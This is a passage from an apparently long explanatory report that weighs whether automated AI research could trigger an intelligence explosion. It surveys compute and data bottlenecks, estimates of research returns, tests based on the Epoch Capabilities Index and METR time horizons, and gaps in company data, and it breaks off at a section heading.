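The growth of broad capability depends on how much each improvement in algorithms still adds to it. Suppose algorithms improve at an accelerating pace, with successive doublings taking 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, but those doublings raise broad capability by 20%, 10% and 5% respectively. Broad capability then grows by about 4.4% a month during the first doubling, 2.9% during the second and 1.9% during the third. Customers would see progress slow down even as research inside the company sped up.

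Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to bring breakthroughs in fields such as computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier ones. This could happen if developers run out of the data that broad skills require. AI can practise without limit on tasks that are easy to check, but nobody can quickly check whether a new school timetable suits the teachers.

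But a narrow acceleration might spread to other tasks. An AI that was only trying to improve its benchmark scores could discover a much better way to learn from a few examples, or to update its weights while in use. Such a discovery would also help with school timetables, where the main obstacle is that good examples are scarce.

### Spurts

Acceleration could also be real but short. Developers work hard to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. AI might achieve that in a week instead of a year. Progress measured during that week would appear to accelerate dramatically, but the kernel could not be made any faster afterwards.

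Other algorithms have much higher ceilings, and some have already improved by orders of magnitude. But a process that AI can improve without limit may use only part of the total compute. Suppose a training run needs 100 units of compute, 50 for a process that AI can optimise and 50 for one that it can't. If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the run needs 55 units. If AI makes it a million times as efficient, the run still needs just over 50. To reduce the total below 50, AI would have to learn to improve the second process too.

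Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where checking results takes few resources, as in making models cheaper to run, and smaller ones where it takes many, as in designing new architectures (the basic layouts of neural networks). In related work, Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. AI very quickly picks every apple it can reach, but then has to wait until somebody makes it taller. If the apples it picks make it tall enough to reach the next branch, these bursts of progress may merge into sustained growth. Otherwise, each burst will end, and another will start only when people or extra chips make it possible.

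### Compute for experiments

A company with millions of automated researchers could still be held back by a shortage of chips, although the models of automation discussed so far suggest that it would have solved most of its problems. Testing a new training method usually means training a model with it, and a fixed stock of chips can train only a limited number of models at once. Extra researchers may then spend their time waiting for chips.

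How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make up for having few experiments. Economists measure such trade-offs with an elasticity of substitution, the same kind of quantity as σ. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, cites an estimate of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure held for researchers and experimental compute, and a company started out spending equally on the two, unlimited research labour would raise its output only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett conclude that an elasticity of 0.7 would end an explosion based on software alone before efficiency had risen tenfold. They admit that there is no good estimate for AI research, which may be very different from manufacturing.

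More efficient algorithms could ease the compute bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a company can run 100 test models at once and then doubles its training efficiency. It can now run 200 of the same tests. But it also wants to build a final model that is twice as advanced, meaning one that would previously have taken twice the compute. If only test models that are also twice as advanced can predict how the final model will behave, the company can again run only 100 at once, and it must now divide them among twice as many automated researchers.

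The central question is whether experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to inform. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if they must. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and automated researchers might discover better methods of extrapolation. But small experiments may miss effects that appear only at large scale.

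Algorithmic progress may also depend on growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that many past algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough training compute to benefit from it, so progress stops soon after the company stops getting more chips. But developers may have found algorithms that suit ever-larger training runs because they were planning such runs. If they had expected to have the same chips for ten years, they might have looked for different improvements, and automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for those.

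### Data

Internet text for training is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers also train models on expert demonstrations, but an expert can't easily demonstrate how to do something better than any expert can.

The proposed solution is for AI to generate its own data, as models already do when they learn from their own attempts at mathematics problems. Much of AI research can generate data in the same way, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. Data is most plentiful where results are easiest to check, which is another reason to expect narrow acceleration.

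Researchers disagree about how much of past progress came from data. Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, some of it may be hard to repeat. For example, filtering low-quality text out of web pages is probably a one-off gain. Post-training data is more promising, because developers can keep inventing new exercises that can be marked automatically, and AI can help write them. Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most improvements in algorithms get more out of each piece of data, in which case better algorithms would themselves relieve a data shortage.

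A weakness of automatic marking is that somebody has to write the marking scheme. An AI trained on many badly designed exercises becomes very good at those exercises, but not necessarily at the skill they were meant to teach. Designing good exercises for vague skills itself requires judgement.

### Research judgement

Researchers often call this judgement "taste". It includes knowing which question is worth three months' work, when a surprising result is probably a bug, and when to give up. Companies have few clean records of it, and feedback on these decisions is slow. If AI remains poor at it, people will have to make those decisions, and research can't go faster than they can make them.

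An AI with weaker judgement than a human researcher can compensate by running more experiments. Suppose an experienced researcher picks a promising idea one time in five, and an AI does so one time in twenty. The AI can match the researcher's discoveries by running four times as many experiments. This works well if each experiment needs little compute, but it can worsen the existing shortage of compute for experiments. An AI with excellent judgement would waste fewer experiments and so ease that shortage.

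AI might also learn to judge well by predicting the results of experiments and checking its predictions against the outcomes. This is easier for small, quick experiments than for research programmes that take years. People could concentrate on the few decisions that matter most. If 1,000 researchers stopped writing code and only chose directions and examined results, they could supervise much more work than they do today, though probably not the work of 20 million colleagues.

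Chan and colleagues think that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They base this on a theoretical result, and acknowledge that nobody has the data to say which tasks will stay hard or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

### Chips and the wider economy

Many of these bottlenecks become less severe if a company can get more chips. This section has so far assumed a fixed supply of hardware, which is reasonable over months. Over several years, AI could help design better chips and build more factories, and revenue from AI could pay for both.

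*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses these wider loops together. In its model, progress in one area of technology makes research in other areas more productive. For example, better software makes it possible to run more automated chip designers, and the better chips they design can run more automated programmers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the economy reinvests part of the extra output in research and computing power. Growth keeps accelerating if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, known as diminishing returns.

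The mathematical condition for acceleration uses a table of elasticities, which lists how strongly each stock, such as algorithms or training compute, speeds up the growth of each other stock. The table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the combined strength of all the loops, must be above one. Cunningham and colleagues show that for AI this is equivalent to the strengths of three channels adding up to more than one: the central software loop, the training compute and data that extra output pays for, and the research compute it pays for. If their strengths, after adjustment for rising difficulty, were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.15, the total would be 1.05, which is enough to sustain acceleration even though no single channel could do so alone.

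Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI automates all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The model reaches a singularity within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that if AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, 13% is enough for explosive growth and 8% is enough to double the economy's steady growth rate.

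These thresholds are so low largely because the version of the model that produces them assumes that more automated work can always make up for a shortage of human work. This is equivalent to setting σ to 1, where Tadepalli's capability condition requires only that AI's capabilities improve at all. With real bottlenecks, each additional AI worker is worth less than the last, and growth gradually slows. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, and show that AI can still overcome them if it takes over new tasks quickly enough. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

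Rising difficulty has historically been a much smaller problem in chip research than in other fields. In the model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements, but their order makes sense because software improvements require new ideas, while a second chip factory can match the first one's output without any.

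The loops that seem most likely to work are also the slowest, because they depend on factories and data centres that need electricity, land and permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Any economy will also spend only a limited share of its income on chips. If AI doesn't raise output fast enough to pay for the next round of investment, the economic loop stalls.

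### The case for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett think that the attention given to AI research is misplaced, because they expect AI to transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. They think that AI used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but that the same technology would add more by doing work in the rest of the economy.

American labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute only about a fifth of that growth to research and development, around half to giving workers more and better equipment, and the rest to such things as improved management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a company selling artificial workers would find most of its customers outside research.

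They also doubt that AI could automate research first. An official survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. They judge that only six of these require nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and that only one of the six is among the five most important tasks. The other tasks involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of a scientist's work, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

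The growth figures come from an economy in which research effort grew slowly, so they are a weak guide to one in which it grows a hundredfold within a few years, though the rising difficulty of research would certainly offset some of the increase. The example of medical science is also not very relevant to AI research, where nobody has to handle toxic materials. Erdil and Barnett's better argument is that AI researchers still have to carry out long projects, coordinate with colleagues and use a computer skilfully, and that an AI able to do all this could do many other office jobs.

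*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research might be automated first anyway. The earliest AI workers may be expensive to run, in which case companies will use them to replace their most expensive employees, such as AI researchers. Research also tolerates mistakes. A scientist can have a successful career with nine bad ideas and one brilliant one, but a surgeon can't fail that often. And few laws require a human to do AI research, whereas many jobs in medicine are legally reserved for humans.

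The reply also distinguishes economic value from strategic importance. A government that fears a rival might use its scarce AI systems for chip design or cyber operations, even if automating the country's offices would add more to national income. The reply also notes that Erdil and Barnett consider the software loop but not the one through chip technology. That omission is significant, given how much hardware research matters in Davidson and colleagues' model.

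Erdil and Barnett also argue that scientists have automated parts of their work for decades, including much of the programming, without any explosion. Amdahl's law offers a simple explanation, since those tools left most of the work to people. A commenter on the forum reply adds that AI coding tools had only recently become good and that many organisations had barely begun to use them. The absence of an explosion by early 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what better tools would do.

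Answering critics of the essay on LessWrong, one co-author agreed that AI will eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything, but did not see how that undermined the argument about where the value would come from. The two sides disagree more sharply about the order of events. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code inside AI companies, while its effects on other paid work were still patchy. This fits the view that AI research will be automated early, although code is the part of research that is easiest to check.

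The order of automation matters because it affects how much warning people would get. If Erdil and Barnett are right, waves of automation will disrupt ordinary jobs well before science and technology accelerate dramatically, and voters will have reacted by then. If AI research is automated first, the acceleration could begin inside a few companies while most people's jobs have changed little.

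## Estimates from past research effort and progress

In many fields, keeping progress at the same pace has taken more and more research effort. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) for computer chips, agriculture, drug development and other areas. They measured effort by converting research spending into a number of researchers. By 2014, doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as much effort as in the early 1970s.

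This steep rise in research effort doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period. The returns to research effort, r, were therefore close to 5, far above the threshold of 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate r at about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for GPUs, the chips behind most AI, between 2006 and 2022. They think both estimates may be somewhat too high. Chan and colleagues point out that research spending pays for equipment as well as people. If only the number of researchers could grow, as in a software intelligence explosion, r would be lower.

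### Estimating r for AI software

The same method works for AI software, with algorithmic efficiency in place of chip density. A crude version needs only two growth rates. Eth and Davidson report that algorithms in general, not just in AI, improved by a median of 28% a year over several decades. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, which they advise treating with great caution, since most programmers don't spend their time looking for better algorithms.

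They put more weight on an Epoch AI study of image recognition, where the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. When effort is measured by the number of researchers in the field, the study's central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

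These figures mostly cover training efficiency. They leave out much of what developers do to a model after its initial training, and they don't fully count entirely new abilities. Eth and Davidson think that correcting each omission could double the estimate, which brings their best guess for r to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and automated researchers might not. These adjustments are judgements, and they change the answer about as much as the data do.

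Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured research effort by counting published papers, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more, and compared the growth in papers with the growth in efficiency.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
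| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

All three central estimates imply that fully automated research would accelerate. But two of the intervals extend well below 1, and all three depend on the growth equation being correct and papers being a good measure of effort.

Paper counts miss much of the research behind progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work, but including all of computer vision would add thousands of papers that did nothing for language models. The direction of the error depends on whether the missing research grew faster or slower than the counted research.

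As a check, Ho and Whitfill also estimated effort from the inputs of one company, OpenAI, between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, or 1.88 doublings, and its staff about 2.3-fold, or 1.23 doublings. They guessed that two-thirds of research spending went on compute, so they gave compute two-thirds of the weight. Language models became about three times as efficient each year, which is 1.59 doublings. The result is

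r = 1.59 ÷ (0.67 × 1.88 + 0.33 × 1.23) ≈ 0.96

This is half their paper-based estimate for language models, largely because OpenAI's inputs grew so fast. OpenAI also benefits from research at universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including that research would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r.

A larger problem is that compute accounts for two-thirds of the effort in this calculation. If the number of automated researchers doubles but compute for experiments doesn't grow, total research effort rises by only about 26%, under the standard assumption that the two inputs partly substitute for each other. The effective r is then a third of the estimate, which lowers the figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. Ho and Whitfill note that all their central estimates fall below 1 after this adjustment.

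### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers also disagree about the speed of algorithmic progress, the other input to the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year. The estimate for the initial training on large amounts of text is threefold, and the two for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and tenfold. If research effort tripled every year, these rates would give an r of 1, 1.1 and 2.1 respectively.

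The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. With the same growth in effort, that interval would give values of r from 0.6 to 3.6. Ho acknowledges that his answer might vary for arbitrary reasons.

There are two main ways to make such an estimate. The simpler is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Often only a handful of models are suitable, and some lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The alternative is to fit an equation for performance, compute and time to a larger set of models. This uses more data, but the result depends on the choice of equation. One of Ho's own papers assumed that every company has equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill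 has argued that progress might be as much as nine times slower than that paper found, and Ho calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal.

Both approaches rely on incomplete data. Companies have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use for training, and they publish even less about post-training, where many recent gains have occurred. Some developers also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes software look better than it is. Still, different methods keep producing estimates of severalfold gains per year, and a direct comparison of two OpenAI models gives a similar estimate. gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold gain per year.

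Tenfold progress a year would mean a million-fold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The changes in design seem too modest to explain all of that. Some of the gain probably came from better training data, including data written by other models. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities for 3% of the training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so a measure that counts only the second training run understates the compute that the progress took.

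### Gains that appear only at large scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found another explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Replacing the older LSTM design with a modern transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ calculations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large.

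The improvements studied together give an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold since 2012 when extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023. Almost all of that gain came from changes that help more at larger scale. The two most important were the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The other improvements multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6 over eleven years, or 9% a year.

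A small example from Cunningham and colleagues shows how this can mislead. Let A be the quality of a company's algorithms and T its training compute, and let the capability of its models be

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 20, or to a million, does nothing more, because the company lacks the compute to benefit. An automated research team could make discovery after discovery without producing a better model.

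Now let A be 20 and let the company double its compute from 10 to 20. Capability rises from 100 to 400. The company has discovered no new algorithms, but the extra compute has let it start to benefit from one it already had. An analyst who assumes that capability is algorithms times compute would attribute a factor of two to compute and wrongly conclude that algorithms had become twice as good. If some past progress was of this kind, estimates of r are too high for a world in which compute stops growing.

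The real situation is surely less extreme than this formula. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments with at most 10¹⁸ calculations and extrapolated to 10²³, and the dependence on scale might change between those scales. They also left out improvements in data and post-training. Epoch AI notes that models improved a lot in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if better algorithms only help at ever larger scale.

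### Whether researchers can replace compute

Ho and Whitfill's reduction of r by two-thirds depends on an assumption about how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the mix of researchers and compute responded to changes in wages and the price of compute. When compute gets cheaper, a company that can easily substitute it for researchers will buy much more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix.

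The study measured compute in two ways. With total research compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). When compute became 1% cheaper relative to researchers, companies used about 2.6% more of it per researcher. Any value above 1 implies that enough researchers could keep research growing even with a fixed stock of chips.

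The other measure was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. The elasticity was then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, so it was indistinguishable from zero. On that estimate, research needs researchers and frontier-scale experiments in fixed proportions, and adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. An intelligence explosion would then be impossible on fixed hardware, whatever the value of r.

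The same history supports both results because frontier models grew along with the supply of compute. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow a hundredfold, it can run the same number of full-scale experiments as before. As compute became cheaper, companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. But frontier-scale experiments became much more expensive, and companies did not replace them with people, which looks like fixed proportions.

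More data of the same kind might therefore not settle whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, measuring how much progress each group makes, and then testing whether the improvements still work in larger runs. The last step is difficult because testing an idea at frontier scale takes a frontier company's compute.

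### A test based on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback from today's AI is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

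The condition for acceleration multiplies three numbers:

returns to research × extra research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which puts the returns to research at 1. The 6.5 comes from the past relationship between training compute and index scores, in which doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as many points. The missing number must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

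Doubling efficiency makes AI 4.5 points better. With returns of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research effort. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double the effort and the pace holds steady, while a larger gain per point makes progress accelerate.

To see how much a point has been worth, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assumed that the older model made researchers no more productive, and that recent models make them four times as productive, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. The gain per point is then

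4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9%, which is below the threshold. To average 15% per point over the same 16 points, uplift would have to be about twelvefold.

That apparently comfortable margin depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. The table changes only that speed and keeps research effort growing threefold a year.

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency each year | Returns to research | Threshold per index point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
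|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

With Ho's best guess of tenfold progress, the reported fourfold uplift would already be enough.

The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. The figure also covers only the productivity of people, who are one input to research among several. If researchers account for a third of spending and the other inputs stay the same, making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60%. This works out to 3% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

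On the other hand, 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming much more useful. If uplift had risen from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last six points would have added 18%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

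They also suggest calculating the gain per point without asking staff how productive they feel, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by the percentage of extra copies of a model that one index point is worth. Estimates from 2023 imply that a point is worth between 15% and 30% more copies. At the top of that range, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. At the bottom, even spending the whole budget that way would fall just short. No AI company publishes the actual share, and the estimates of what a point is worth come from much older models.

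### A test based on efficiency and time horizons

Tadepalli's calibration in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tests whether progress would eventually accelerate on fixed hardware if past trends continued. The model has one condition for efficiency and one for capability, and each requires the corresponding returns to exceed 1.

Efficiency returns are the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research staff. Tadepalli estimates that research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year. The most relevant kind of efficiency is how little compute a trained model needs to do a given task, because that determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Data on this kind of efficiency are scarce, so he combined one estimate of it with three estimates of training efficiency.

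| Evidence | Gain each year | Weight | Efficiency returns from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of answering graduate-level science questions, after allowing for better hardware | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training compute for language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

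The weighted average gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. The last row, from Gundlach and colleagues, shows that automated research would slow down almost at once if only the gains that work at any scale continued on fixed hardware.

Capability returns measure how quickly the human share of research shrinks. Nobody has a list of all research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated these returns from METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes successfully half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He separates the growth due to software, which he puts at 46%, from the growth due to additional compute, because only software keeps improving when hardware is fixed.

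Next he estimated how much research work lies beyond the current horizon, using the spread of working hours across METR's test tasks. He assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Among the long tasks, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the hours that still need a human. After adjusting for how well automated tasks can substitute for those left to people, he got capability returns of 3.45.

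The evidence for this figure is thin. Only 15 of the tasks with measured times took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Tadepalli has to assume that the same pattern holds for projects lasting months, where research judgement matters most. Fitting the pattern to tasks longer than one hour, instead of four, would lower the estimate of capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much of science.

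To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the inputs.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% is a share of simulations, and he chose the ranges for their inputs to span the published evidence. He warns that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Like the model, the simulations leave out compute for experiments. When he counts that compute as a research input, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year. Using that rate with the central estimate for efficiency would lower efficiency returns to 0.8.

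A more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

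This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. They tested the feedback at today's level of automation, while Tadepalli examined where it would lead as automation advances. Both put the returns to better algorithms very close to 1, so a modest error in either direction would change the conclusion.

### Biases and missing company data

Rapid growth in compute probably makes past returns to research effort look too high, while incomplete measurement of progress may make them look too low.

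| Source of error | Likely effect on estimated returns | Company data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grew along with research | Too high if hardware stays fixed | Spending on experiments, and results from teams with different compute budgets |
| Some gains appear only at large scale | Too high if hardware stays fixed | Efficiency gains measured at several scales |
| Estimates leave out much of post-training | Too low | Compute for each stage of training since 2024 |
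| Company figures leave out slower-growing university research | Too low | None; this needs data from outside the companies |
| Total staff stands in for researchers | Either way | Staff numbers by role and seniority |
| Training efficiency stands in for the cost of running AI | Either way | Compute needed to do the same tasks with successive models |
| Companies don't report how much AI labour they use in research | Too high if that labour is growing fastest | Spending on running AI for research |

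Omitting coding AI from estimates of research effort has become a more serious problem. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates that count only staff and experiments leave out this extra effort, so they would wrongly attribute any resulting progress to high returns on research effort.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures in a standard form. Much of the information is already in company accounts and training logs, so it should not be hard to collect, although companies may regard it as commercially sensitive. Finding out how well researchers can replace compute would take more work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning staff and chips to different teams, but this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour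 instead. A survey would be cheaper still, and could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be partly guesswork, because few will have seen either researchers or compute double while the other stayed the same.

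## Experiments on AI doing or assisting AI research

Most experiments on automated AI research give an AI agent one well-defined problem and compare its result with what people achieved. They are most convincing in engineering, where a computer can score the result and many people have attempted similar problems. Scientific judgement is much harder to test, and AI has done worse on most existing tests of it.

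### Time horizons

To calculate time horizons, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it uses the average time of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^s)

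Here t is the time the task takes a person, and s describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives a horizon for 80% success, which is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the following figures, taken from METR's data in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
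|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon is hardly any longer. Its two horizons imply that s is about 0.6, so its success rate falls very gradually as tasks get longer. The curve predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed at 81% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 40-hour tasks. Someone who gave it a series of one-hour jobs would still have to find the roughly one in five that went wrong. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

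A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, so its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gives mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. When METR (2026) expanded its test to 228 tasks in January, it found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, although in March it corrected an error in its calculations. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 500 hours, or about three months' work, around the start of 2028. Chan and colleagues cite similar extrapolations, which suggest that AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

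The 228 tasks are now too easy to measure the best models, and only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results from METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But the times people need for the longest tasks are estimates, so the comparison with people is weakest for the tasks most like a real research project.

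The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons changed much more. For example, METR's calculation ignores people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look easier than they are. Counting those failures lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

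*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Clark's *Automating AI Research* gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024, so progress in that period looks more impressive than it was. More recent progress isn't affected, because above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

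The main weakness of time horizons is that they are measured on tasks that are tidier than real work and require no knowledge of a project's history. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours, since someone who knew the project well would be faster. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, which suggests a 50% horizon of only two or three hours on that work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. Both measurements could be accurate, but OpenAI's is the better guide to how much work a company can delegate.

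### Research engineering

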